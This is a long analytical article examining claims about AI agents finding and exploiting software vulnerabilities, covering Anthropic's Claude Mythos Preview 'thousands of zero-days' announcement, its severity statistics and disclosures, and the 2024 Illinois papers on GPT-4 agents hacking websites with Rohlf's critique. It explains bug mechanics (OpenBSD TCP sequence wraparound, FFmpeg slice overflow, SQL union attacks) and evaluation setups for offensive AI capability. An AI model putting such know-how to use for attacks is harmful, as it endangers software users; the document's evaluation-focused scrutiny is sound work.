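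The second test is closer to the Illinois one. It used 21 flaws in the core of Windows from January and February 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. These flaws could count as "zero-days" under the 2024 abstract's definition. Xiao and colleagues call them N-days and mention the cutoffs only when describing how they chose the flaws. Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 to crash Windows, and used eight of them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

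| Test | Flaws already public? | Newer than the training data? | What the agent learned about the flaw | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Zero-day |
| Its comparison agent | Yes | Yes | Description | One-day |
| The one-day paper | Yes | 11 of 15 | Description | One-day |
| *CVE-Bench*, first scenario | Yes | Depends on the model | Nothing | Zero-day |
| *CVE-Bench*, second scenario | Yes | Depends on the model | Description | One-day |
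| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Yes | Yes | Patch and advisory | N-day |

The flaws in all six rows were public, and the label depended on what the agent was told: a test was called "zero-day" if the agent was given no information about the flaw. The Anthropic study also fits this pattern, because its models were given the patch. It does not show what Xiao and colleagues would have called a test that gave the models no information, although a published flaw would still have been an N-day by their definition.

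The Firefox patches also expose a grey area in the established terms. Mozilla publishes a fix in its source code before it ships the new version to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first exploit. An attacker who had started when that fix appeared could have had the exploit ready about 18 days before the patched browser shipped. During those days, Mozilla knew about the flaw and anyone could read the fix, but ordinary users could not yet install it, so the flaw was still a zero-day in the widest sense that Fortra describes.

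## Were the "thousands of zero-days" of 2026 zero-days?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. The term fits these findings better than it fitted the Illinois test set, because the model was searching current software for flaws that nobody had reported. The number was harder to support, because Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand when it made the claim. Outside firms have since confirmed several thousand findings as real, but they often rated them less serious than the model did, and attackers can't use every real flaw.

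### Anthropic's two definitions

Anthropic made the claim when it launched Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies and open-source developers use Claude Mythos Preview to fix their software before attackers have a similar model. The announcement defined zero-days as "flaws that were previously unknown to the software's developers" (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Mythos #2*). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), calls them "bugs that were not previously known to exist".

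A flaw that a spy agency has found and kept secret meets the announcement's definition but not the technical post's. Anthropic cannot rule out an earlier secret discovery for any of its findings, and it cannot search every software maker's private records. It can only check whether someone has already published or fixed the flaw. Still, both definitions are close to how most practitioners use the term, and neither depends on what was in the model's training data.

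Training data did influence the choice of test. Mythos Preview was already scoring near the maximum on existing benchmarks, and when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. A zero-day has no published walkthrough, so they reasoned that the discovery "must be genuine". Searching for unknown flaws is also useful because software makers can then fix them.

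### Fortra's objection

Fortra argues that "zero-day" stops working as a warning if it covers these findings, though it does not dispute that they are impressive. When Anthropic finds a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and reports it privately, an administrator who hears the warning can do nothing about it, because there is no known attack and no patch to install.

Many people do use the word this way, as RAND did in 2017. Fortra's author admits that Wikipedia now includes the sense he dislikes, though he is suspicious of the roughly 30 references to three or four books that someone added to the page. He also wrongly says that Anthropic uses the word to mean "any vulnerability without a patch", when both of the company's definitions depend on who knows of the flaw. If a software maker has known about a flaw for two months and not fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day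 in the sense he attacks, but not in either of Anthropic's. His sense and Anthropic's coincide only for newly found flaws.

He would prefer the original meaning of "zero-day", an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability, which includes the exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. As a compromise, he would accept using the term for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that have no patch. Oddly, that definition would exclude the FreeBSD exploit on the day the model wrote it, because nobody had disclosed the flaw yet, even though the alarm was about working attacks on undisclosed flaws.

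Fortra is right about how the announcement was likely to sound to administrators, but its argument that the usage is an abuse is weaker. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by writing "previously unknown vulnerabilities", which is what it meant.

### What 198 reviews can support

The technical post refers to "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". The model assigned these ratings. Anthropic had hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's makers. In the 198 reports they had reviewed, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89 percent and was within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, but acknowledged that they could not be certain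 of this.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* complains in its headline that the claim rests on "just 198 manual reviews". But 198 is a reasonable sample size. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the usual 95 percent interval for exact agreement would be

0.89 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) = 0.89 ± 0.044,

or about 85 to 93 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better for proportions near 100 percent, gives 84 to 93. The total number of findings hardly matters here. A random sample of 198 is about as informative about ten thousand reports as about two thousand.

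The sample was not random, because Anthropic sorted the findings and sent the most severe ones to the contractors. This could have biased the result in either direction. Flaws that appear severe may be easier to confirm than doubtful ones, but the model's overestimates would also be concentrated among the top-ranked findings. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it cannot correct for this bias.

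A single agreement rate can also hide large differences between severity levels. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares the model's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 findings, as of 2 November. Exact agreement was 88 percent, almost the same as in April, but it was very uneven:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
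| Critical | 302 | 170 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 79% |

The overall rate is high mainly because most of the findings were rated "high". The firms lowered 110 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings to "high" and 22 to "medium" or "low". At that rate, they would agree with about 560 of every thousand "critical" ratings. April's figure of "over a thousand" critical vulnerabilities therefore looks like the weakest part of the extrapolation.

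Even this table probably makes the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they are, since it covers only findings in Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, a list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. In May, The Decoder gave figures for a broader group, the 6,202 findings in open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, had checked 1,752 of them, finding that 90.6 percent were real and confirming 62.4 percent as high or critical. In the November table, by contrast, the firms left 96 percent of the model's high and critical ratings in those two levels. A likely reason is that Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it reports, so the ones that reviewers downgrade are less likely to reach the ledger.

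If the 62.4 percent is typical, about 3,870 of the 6,202 ratings correspond to vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That total is still in the thousands, but considerably lower than the original 89 percent suggested.

Software makers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. Garrity (2026), a researcher at the vulnerability-and-attack-tracking company VulnCheck, examined the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was almost five months old. Among findings that both Claude and the maker had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the makers 51.3 percent. Anthropic says makers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not have. For example, a maker may treat a crash as minor because the affected part rarely handles untrusted files. That may explain part of the gap, but makers know how their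 software is used, and they still disagreed with the model very often.

### From a bug to a working exploit

Agreement on severity does not show that anyone can carry out an attack. A bug is any mistake in a program. Many bugs are harmless, and only some, alone or in combination, amount to a vulnerability. Whether an attacker can exploit a vulnerability in practice depends on the defences around it, and the strongest proof that they can is a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes exploit primitives, which are building blocks such as the ability to overwrite memory, from complete attack chains.

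The OpenBSD case shows how a harmless bug can become a vulnerability. When computers exchange data over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, they number the bytes, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the "holes", the ranges still missing. The code checked that the end of each reported range made sense, but not the start. This was harmless by itself, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

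Mythos Preview then found a second bug. If one report both removed the only hole and added a new one, the program tried to attach the new hole to a list entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. For this to happen, the start of the range had to be at or below the hole and also above the highest byte received, which should have been impossible. But TCP numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero. OpenBSD decided whether *a* came before *b* by testing whether *a* − *b*, read as a signed 32-bit number, was negative, which works only when the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart. Since OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, an attacker could put it about 2³¹ away and make both comparisons true.

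The 27-year-old bug is a real vulnerability that lets an attacker repeatedly crash an OpenBSD machine over the network, but not read its files or take it over. Carlini and colleagues found it in a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

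The flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, is less useful to an attacker. A video frame in the H.264 format consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It fills the empty table with 65,535, the largest number an entry can hold, to mean "no slice". The slice counter has no such limit. If someone makes a frame with 65,536 slices, which no normal video has, the last slice gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues say the vulnerability is not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

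Other cases in the post range from flaws that the model could not exploit to complete takeovers:

| Finding | What the flaws allow | How far the model got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, network code | Crashing a machine remotely | A crash |
| FFmpeg, H.264 decoder | Writing a few bytes outside the allowed memory | A crash |
| Virtual machine monitor, unnamed in April | Writing to the host's memory from a guest system | No working exploit |
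| Linux kernel, over the network | Writing outside the allowed memory | No working exploit after several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, from an ordinary account | Full control, by combining two to four flaws | Nearly a dozen working exploits |
| FreeBSD, file server | Full control over the network | A working exploit |

All six rows can involve zero-days in Anthropic's sense, because its definitions do not require an exploit. An attacker would care mostly about the last two.

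Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview found several potential exploits in Linux but could not use any of them because of the system's layered defences. This is true of the flaws an attacker could reach over the network, but the report leaves out the local attacks, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

### The OSS-Fuzz test

The technical post also describes a separate benchmark that is easy to confuse with the search behind the "thousands". Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand programs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that fuzzes important open-source software. The programs have roughly 7,000 entry points in total, places where a program takes in data, and the model gets one run at each. Anthropic then grades the worst crash the model can cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program executes next.

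Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and a handful at tiers three and four, and it reached the top tier on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had reached tier one in about 150 to 175 cases and tier two about 100 times, but had caused no more than one crash at tier three. The test shows a large improvement between models. It does not estimate how many zero-days Mythos Preview had found elsewhere, because Carlini and colleagues describe it as an internal benchmark, separate from the wider search. In that search, each agent could focus on one file and Anthropic could repeat the runs many times.

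Tom's Hardware correctly traced the "thousands" to the 198 reviews. But it also cited the benchmark's roughly 600 crashes and ten severe results as "not exactly thousands of devastating exploits", as if the benchmark could check the larger number. It called the 7,000 entry points "software stacks" and the crashes "crashable exploits". Anthropic had claimed thousands of vulnerabilities, not exploits, and crashing a program with a strange file does not necessarily give an attacker anything beyond the crash.

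### One CVE or forty

VulnCheck tried to trace the findings through the public CVE catalogue a week after the announcement. On 15 April, 75 CVE records mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in connected products, and 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators. Only one, the FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing.

This count is a useful check on publicity, but a poor estimate of how many flaws the model had found, because most were still secret and software makers fill in the credits of CVE records differently. VulnCheck also thought the named OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws were still under embargo, but Anthropic said in its announcement that the software's makers had patched them all, and a patched flaw may have no CVE.

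The different totals for Firefox do not match well. VulnCheck found 28 Firefox CVEs that credited Anthropic's team, 22 published in February and six in March. All were published before the Mythos Preview announcement, so they are poor evidence of what that model did. Carlini and colleagues say that they had sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them proved real. The two sets may not cover the same flaws, but 112 confirmed bugs evidently need not produce 112 CVEs. Mozilla's figure of 271 from the work with Mythos Preview is likewise a count of Firefox fixes, not CVE entries.

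Findings on Anthropic's dashboard do not always match CVE identifiers or security advisories one-to-one. One finding in FreeBSD has two CVE identifiers, and one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), by July VulnCheck could link 126 published CVEs to the project, out of more than 23,000 findings. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs rose sharply after the April announcement. The rise is consistent with AI models finding many serious flaws, but it cannot be credited to Mythos Preview alone because OpenAI had begun a similar effort.

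Anthropic's averages are a poor guide to the reports any one developer will receive. The results for curl, a common program for transferring data, were much worse than average. Garrity cites its developer Daniel Stenberg, who received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. If nine in ten findings were real in every project, three or more false positives out of five would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Across several hundred projects, a few results like this would still be expected, and a developer who gets one has more reason to write about it.

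### What reviewers and makers have confirmed since

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, the company raised its claim to more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, found together with about 50 partners. The public can follow only the open-source part of the work in any detail:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
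| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to makers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard. The November totals include findings by other Claude models, so not all of those findings are evidence for the claim about Mythos Preview.

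The low number of patches bothered critics early on. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the vulnerabilities but wrote that almost none had been patched and that something about the data was "fishy". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The number is low partly because makers cannot patch flaws nobody has told them about, and by November Anthropic had reported only 13 percent of its candidates. Makers had patched 12 percent of those. Many of the remaining reports may be recent or may have gone to volunteers with little time. Some are also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an outside firm's review, and warns that these may include false positives.

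Garrity doubted Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4 percent, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is a poor test of the rate, since the number of fixes depends on how fast software makers work. The withdrawn and duplicate entries made up 9 percent of the 2,736 then in the ledger, about what one would expect from a true-positive rate of 91 percent. Garrity also objected that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings while he could find only 202 in the ledger that was supposed to document them, and this objection is harder to answer.

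A true positive is also not necessarily a zero-day. Anthropic counts a real flaw as a true positive even if the maker does not intend to fix it or Anthropic later learns that someone else had already reported it. Garrity's June post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By the time of his later post, the ledger contained 18 published findings whose patches came out before Anthropic's report. Some of these flaws may have been unknown when the model found them and become known while they waited for review, which is more likely the longer Anthropic holds a finding.

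According to the November figures, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those. The software's makers had presumably not heard of the other 4,100 or so, which would make them zero-days at that point, unless Anthropic had sent some of them through its direct route.

| Meaning of "zero-day" | Which findings qualified |
|---|---|
| The maker does not know of the flaw | About 4,100 confirmed but unreported findings, minus any that makers had learned of elsewhere |
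| There is no patch (Fortra's widest sense) | Those, plus those of the 4,458 reported and unpatched findings that are real |
| Someone has an exploit for an unknown flaw (Fortra's original sense) | Those with a working exploit, such as the FreeBSD flaw before Anthropic reported it |
| Attackers used the flaw before it was public or patched | At most one by the middle of 2026 |

The last row relies on VulnCheck's count for the first half of the year. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them get*, reports that the count included a single confirmed attack on a flaw from Project Glasswing. If that attack came after the flaw was public and patched, the number is zero. A programme that reports flaws privately should produce a low figure, so this is no criticism of the model. But it means the "thousands of zero-days" of April and the 90 zero-days Google counted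 for 2025 have almost nothing in common except the term.

### The fifteen sealed reports

Because more than 99 percent of the findings had no patch in April, Carlini and colleagues could not publish most of their evidence. They instead published cryptographic hashes of fifteen documents. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone who later gets the file can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file existed in April and has not changed since. A hash is not evidence of what the file contains, and they point out that the file could be empty.

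They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would be 20 August. On 17 July, all fifteen hashes were still in the post.

Anthropic has since published details on its dashboard that fit several items on the April list. They include a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that lets a guest system write outside its own memory, a way around certificate checks in the cryptography library Botan, and a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of FreeBSD. Readers cannot confirm these matches by comparing hashes, because the dashboard uses a longer type of hash, calculated from each finding's details. They would need the original documents. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it would not include the phone lock-screen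 bypass from the April list.

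## What did "autonomously" mean in the 2024 papers on hacking agents?

In two papers from early 2024, "autonomously" meant that nobody helped the agent once it had its instructions. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who criticised both papers, applied a stricter standard, under which the agent would also have to work out its attacks instead of looking them up. The papers give good evidence that GPT-4 could attack software without a person operating it. They don't show how much of each attack it worked out itself, because in the better-known experiment the agent could search the web and the researchers did not publish its logs.

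Both papers came from the Illinois group that went on to write *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

### Fifteen practice websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues built 15 practice websites with different flaws and let agents attack them in a sandbox. The best agent used GPT-4 and had a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six documents about web hacking from the public internet. The researchers told it to hack the website but did not name the flaw, and gave it ten minutes to reach a goal such as stealing private user data.

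The agent made five attempts on each of the 15 sites. It succeeded at least once on 11 of them, and 42.7 percent of all attempts worked. It succeeded every time on the basic SQL injection and CSRF tasks, which the researchers suspect GPT-4 had seen many times in its training data. The four tasks it never solved included an SQL injection that needed an unusual input. GPT-3.5 solved one task, and eight open-source models solved none.

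Some of the attacks took many steps. In a union attack, the attacker makes a database add data from another table to its normal answer. The agent needed 44 tool calls on average to do this, including calls that led nowhere. It had to find out how many columns the answer had, and then how the database was laid out, before it could extract the sensitive data.

Fang and colleagues explain autonomy by contrasting their agent with a chatbot. The agent ran its own commands and read the results, whereas a chatbot can suggest a command but needs a person to run it and report the result before it can suggest the next.

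People had done a good deal of work beforehand, though. The researchers had noticed that agents gave up on promising attacks or got stuck on hopeless ones, so they wrote a detailed prompt encouraging the agent to be creative, follow promising strategies to the end and try new ones after a failure. When the researchers removed either this prompt or the documents, the agent solved none of the hard tasks. When they removed both, its success rate fell to 13 percent, or two tasks out of 15. This help does not make the agent less autonomous in the researchers' sense, because they gave all of it before the run began.

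The group also tried the agent on about 50 live websites. They left out sites unlikely to be vulnerable, such as those with only static pages, and looked for old ones that seemed unmaintained. The agent found an XSS flaw on one of them. The site stored no personal information, and the researchers could not find its creator to report the flaw. The result shows that the agent could find a flaw on a real website, but not how reliably it could do so, because nobody knows how many of the other sites had flaws it missed.

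### The missing comparison with sqlmap

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, criticized the researchers for not comparing the agent with existing tools. Programs such as sqlmap and the website-testing toolkit Burp already found and exploited the same kinds of flaws by sending many inputs until one worked. Rohlf himself had automated "blind" SQL injection, in which the website displays nothing from the database, more than 15 years earlier.

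Fang and colleagues estimated that hacking a website cost $9.81 with their agent and about $80 with a human analyst. But attackers can already exploit SQL injections with sqlmap, which is free, so the saving over a human does not show that the agent gave them anything new.

A comparison with sqlmap would not have been simple, because sqlmap could have attempted only the four SQL injections among the 15 tasks. A person would also have had to decide that sqlmap was the right tool for the site, whereas the agent chose its attacks itself because nobody had told it which to use. Rohlf found the instruction to hack the website strangely imprecise, but that vagueness is partly why the result is an interesting test of autonomy.

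Rohlf also tried to compare the length of the agent's attacks with those of traditional tools, and the agent's numbers looked similar or perhaps a little lower. He assumed that a "function call" in the paper was one request to the website, and marked this as a guess. The guess was probably wrong, because the agent could write a Python script in a single call and the script could send hundreds of requests.

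Rohlf's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The researchers did not publish the prompt or the practice websites, and they did not name the six documents. They wrote that the agent solved one SQL injection after it "read the source code" and found a variable that normally exists only on the server. Rohlf inferred that the agent could see the websites' code, which outside attackers often cannot. Without the websites, nobody can check this or judge how hard the tasks were.

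He was less careful about the live test, where he wrote that the XSS flaw was "not exploitable". The researchers had written only that it caused no concrete harm, because the site held no personal data.

### Thirteen of fifteen, with the description

In April 2024, the group moved from practice websites to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 14 flaws with CVE entries and added ACIDRain, an attack from a 2017 academic paper. ACIDRain sends an online shop overlapping requests that the shop's database handles in the wrong order. The set included website flaws, a faulty Python package and a flaw in runc, which runs software in isolated containers.

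The agent was written in 91 lines of code. It had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search results. It could also retrieve the CVE description of the flaw it was meant to exploit. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, which gives the 87 percent success rate the paper reports. In single attempts it succeeded 40 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws.

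This time the researchers included two existing tools, the scanners ZAP and Metasploit, and gave both a score of zero. They do not mention Rohlf, so it is unclear whether his complaint led them to add the tools. The comparison was inconclusive because they could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages.

The agent failed on two flaws. In Iris, a program for sharing notes on security incidents, it could not navigate the menus. The detailed description of the flaw in Hertzbeat, a monitoring program, was in Chinese, and the researchers thought this might have confused the agent because their prompt was in English.

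Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, doubted the explanation for Hertzbeat, because GPT-4 explained the Chinese advisory to him in detail. But his main objection was to the successes. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, and they were easy to find because the official NVD entry for each of these flaws linked to one. Most were only a few lines long. In the ticketing system alf.io, for example, the exploit was apparently to request a certain web address and read a secret key from the reply.

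An agent with web search could have found these exploits too. Rohlf concluded that the experiment showed GPT-4 working as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined existing pieces of code, but did not show that GPT-4 could write exploits.

### Could every success have been copied?

The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so those exploits can't explain at least two of its successes. One of these was against ACIDRain, which has no CVE entry that could link to an exploit.

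The agent could have remembered those attacks from its training data instead of searching for them. Four of the 15 flaws, including ACIDRain, were public before GPT-4's knowledge cutoff in November 2023, and the agent exploited all four. The other 11 became public after the cutoff, and it exploited nine of them. If Rohlf found exploits for these same 11, search could explain those nine successes and memory could explain the other four. Rohlf did not list his 11, so the overlap is unknown.

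The researchers treated the cutoff as stronger protection than it was. They noted that GPT-4 wrote working code to exploit the flaw in the Python package even though the flaw was not in its training data. But the agent could still have found a write-up online, and Rohlf thought the one for this flaw was so detailed that he would have been surprised if GPT-4 could not follow it.

The number of actions the agent took is weak evidence of whether it did more than paste in a command. Its attempts on alf.io averaged 35 actions, which is a lot for an attack that amounts to one web request, and its attempts on the runc flaw averaged about 11. But an agent can take many actions just to find its way around a website and still copy the decisive step from somebody else.

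### What the fall from 87 to 7 percent isolates

When the researchers removed the CVE descriptions and ran GPT-4 on the same 15 flaws, it exploited one, or 7 percent. Since they changed nothing else, the drop in its success rate measures how much this agent relied on the descriptions.

They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. That is plausible, since an agent without the description has to search the whole program. But a CVE description helps in more than one way:

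- it identifies the type of flaw and often its location;
- it may contain details that the attacker needs for the exploit;
- it gives the agent something to search for, such as the product, the version and the CVE number.

Taking the description away removes all of this help at once. The agent's success rate would have fallen whether it had used the description to work out an exploit itself or to look up somebody else's, so the drop from 87 to 7 percent does not show which it did.

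Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw for five of the 15 vulnerabilities but exploited only one of the five. If the description only told the agent where to look, the agent should have exploited about 87 percent of the flaws it identified, or four of them. This might suggest that the description also supplied part of the attack.

But 87 percent is the success rate over five attempts. An agent that identifies a flaw in only one of its five runs gets only one chance to exploit it, and single attempts succeeded 40 percent of the time. If we treat the five flaws as equally hard, the chance of one success or none is

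0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.34.

A result this low would occur about a third of the time even if the agent knew everything it needed once it had identified the flaw, so this number does not distinguish between the explanations either.

The researchers also report that the agent identified 55.6 percent of the past-cutoff flaws. This cannot be a share of all 11, because no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does, and the agent exploited nine past-cutoff flaws when it had the description. If they calculated it that way, all five identified flaws were newer than the training data, so GPT-4 could not have learned their CVE entries in training. The agent might still have found the entries by searching for the software's name, since the researchers do not mention switching search off for this test.

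### The control that would have decided it

Rohlf proposed giving GPT-4 the CVE description with no way to search the internet. With the two tests that the researchers ran, this would make three of four possible combinations:

| | Web search on | Web search off |
|---|---|---|
| Description given | 13 of 15 exploited | Not tested, apart from one informal trial by Rohlf, which failed |
| No description | 1 of 15 exploited | Not tested |

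If the agent had still exploited about 13 flaws with search off, it would not have needed to look up the published exploits. If it had exploited only one or two, most of its original successes probably depended on retrieval. To rule out memory as well, the researchers would have had to count only the 11 flaws from after the model's training cutoff. They would also have had to restrict the browser and terminal to the target, since an agent can download an exploit without a search engine.

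The test would have cost only about $264, for five attempts at each of the 15 flaws at an average of $3.52 per run.

Even without a new test, logs of the original runs would have shown whether the agent opened a page with an exploit before it attacked, and how closely its code resembled what it had read. The test with search off would still be needed to show whether the agent could write the exploit itself, because an agent may look up an exploit that it could have written without help.

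The researchers withheld the prompt from the public version for ethical reasons and because OpenAI asked them to. They offered to share it on request. Rohlf doubted that publishing their work would have endangered anyone, since attackers probably had similar tools already. Even if OpenAI's caution was justified, the researchers could have reported how many successful runs had opened a published exploit, since that number would not have helped an attacker. For their later paper on teams of agents, the group did check by hand that the agents had not looked up the vulnerabilities.

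Rohlf's own trial is a weak substitute. He gave GPT-4 a CVE description and it failed because the description left out a file descriptor, a number that a program uses to refer to an open file. He does not name the flaw, but this detail fits the one in runc. He also does not mention giving the model any tools. An agent with a terminal could have tried different numbers on the target until one worked, so a failure without tools is little evidence of what the agent could do.

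### Acting alone and working without answers

"Autonomous" can mean that a system acts without a person, or that it works without being given the answers. A system can do one without the other. The Slammer worm spread without human direction, but its author had supplied the whole attack. A chatbot can work out a new exploit itself while a person types every command.

Suppose the April agent reads a CVE description, searches for the CVE number, opens the write-up that the entry links to, changes the address in the exploit and runs it. Nobody has touched the keyboard since the prompt, so the agent acted autonomously as the researchers use the word. The difficult part also came from whoever wrote the exploit, so Rohlf's description is accurate too. Each result in the papers reads differently under the two descriptions:

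| Result | In the researchers' terms | In Rohlf's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 15 practice sites | The agent chose its attacks and carried them out without human feedback | It tried well-known attacks until one worked, as existing tools do |
| One flaw on about 50 live sites | The agent found a flaw on a real website by itself | It found one minor flaw on sites that people had picked as likely to be vulnerable |
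| 13 of 15 real flaws with the description | The agent exploited real software with nobody acting after the prompt | A scanner followed the CVE entry to existing exploits and ran them |
| 1 of 15 without the description | Finding flaws is harder than exploiting them | Without the entry to lead it to existing exploits, the scanner could do little |

Rohlf's version of the third row is his best guess, since neither he nor anyone else outside the group had seen the logs.

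He claims more in his titles than his arguments support. He denied that the agent could hack autonomously, but by his own account it searches for an exploit and uses it without help. That may be all that matters to a company that has not installed a patch. Real attackers can also search the web, so a test that allows searching is a realistic way to measure the danger from published flaws. The weaker models had the same framework but exploited nothing, which suggests that finding the pieces of an exploit and putting them together was a real ability in early 2024.

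The researchers went further and wrote that the results suggested an "emergent capability" in GPT-4, although they added that this needed more investigation. If the agent was copying exploits, the ability that emerged was competent use of tools. The researchers noticed that the weaker models seemed much worse at using tools.

The researchers still chose the targets and supplied the documents or descriptions. In the April test, they also checked by hand whether each exploit had worked. They do not mention anyone approving the agents' steps, even on the live websites.

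### Kang's later statements and other reactions

Neither Daniel Kang, who led the work, nor his co-authors appear to have answered Rohlf publicly. Eleven days after Rohlf's second reply, Adams (2024) quoted Kang in a University of Illinois article, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, as saying that the work was, as far as he knew, "the first of a kind that LLM agents can do this autonomous hacking". The article does not mention the criticism. Kang's claim was about language-model agents, so sqlmap's being older does not refute it, but readers cannot learn from the claim how the agents compared with sqlmap.

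The group later conceded some of the limits. In the paper on their benchmark, *CVE-Bench*, they wrote that earlier research, including their own, covered too few tasks and types of attack to simulate real conditions. In a talk about the benchmark in April 2025, Kang called existing benchmarks "either ad hoc" or based on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang later wrote in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they had to stop agents from scoring through shortcuts. That work dealt with loopholes in the grading and does not answer the question about published exploits in the 2024 test.

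Some practitioners shared Rohlf's doubts. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the second reply on Dailydave, a security mailing list. A follow-up in the same thread quotes the view that only the speed of exploits and patches matters, and that the humans who patch are losing. Koshy answered that this was probably a separate issue and compared the state of AI to the age of the Hindenburg airship. Yuval Wollman, president of the security company CyberProof, said in ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* that talk about ChatGPT on criminal forums had risen sharply but had not yet led to more effective attacks.

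The 87 percent figure spread more widely than these doubts about it. OECD's *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, even called the published flaws "zero-day vulnerabilities". Two years later, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still presented the figure as autonomous exploitation, without mentioning that the agent had the CVE description.

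### Which of Rohlf's judgements have aged badly

In April 2024, Rohlf saw little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. There is much more evidence now. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits for a flaw with no public exploit, and released the code and raw data. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark for exploit writing, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities with its safeguards switched off. In Anthropic's test on Firefox patches, the models had no internet access, so they could not have fetched their exploits from the web.

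Rohlf also called it a "false narrative" that AI models were dangerous for cyber security, but he limited this to the models of the time. Later models do not prove him wrong about GPT-4 or show whether its agent copied the exploits in the April test.

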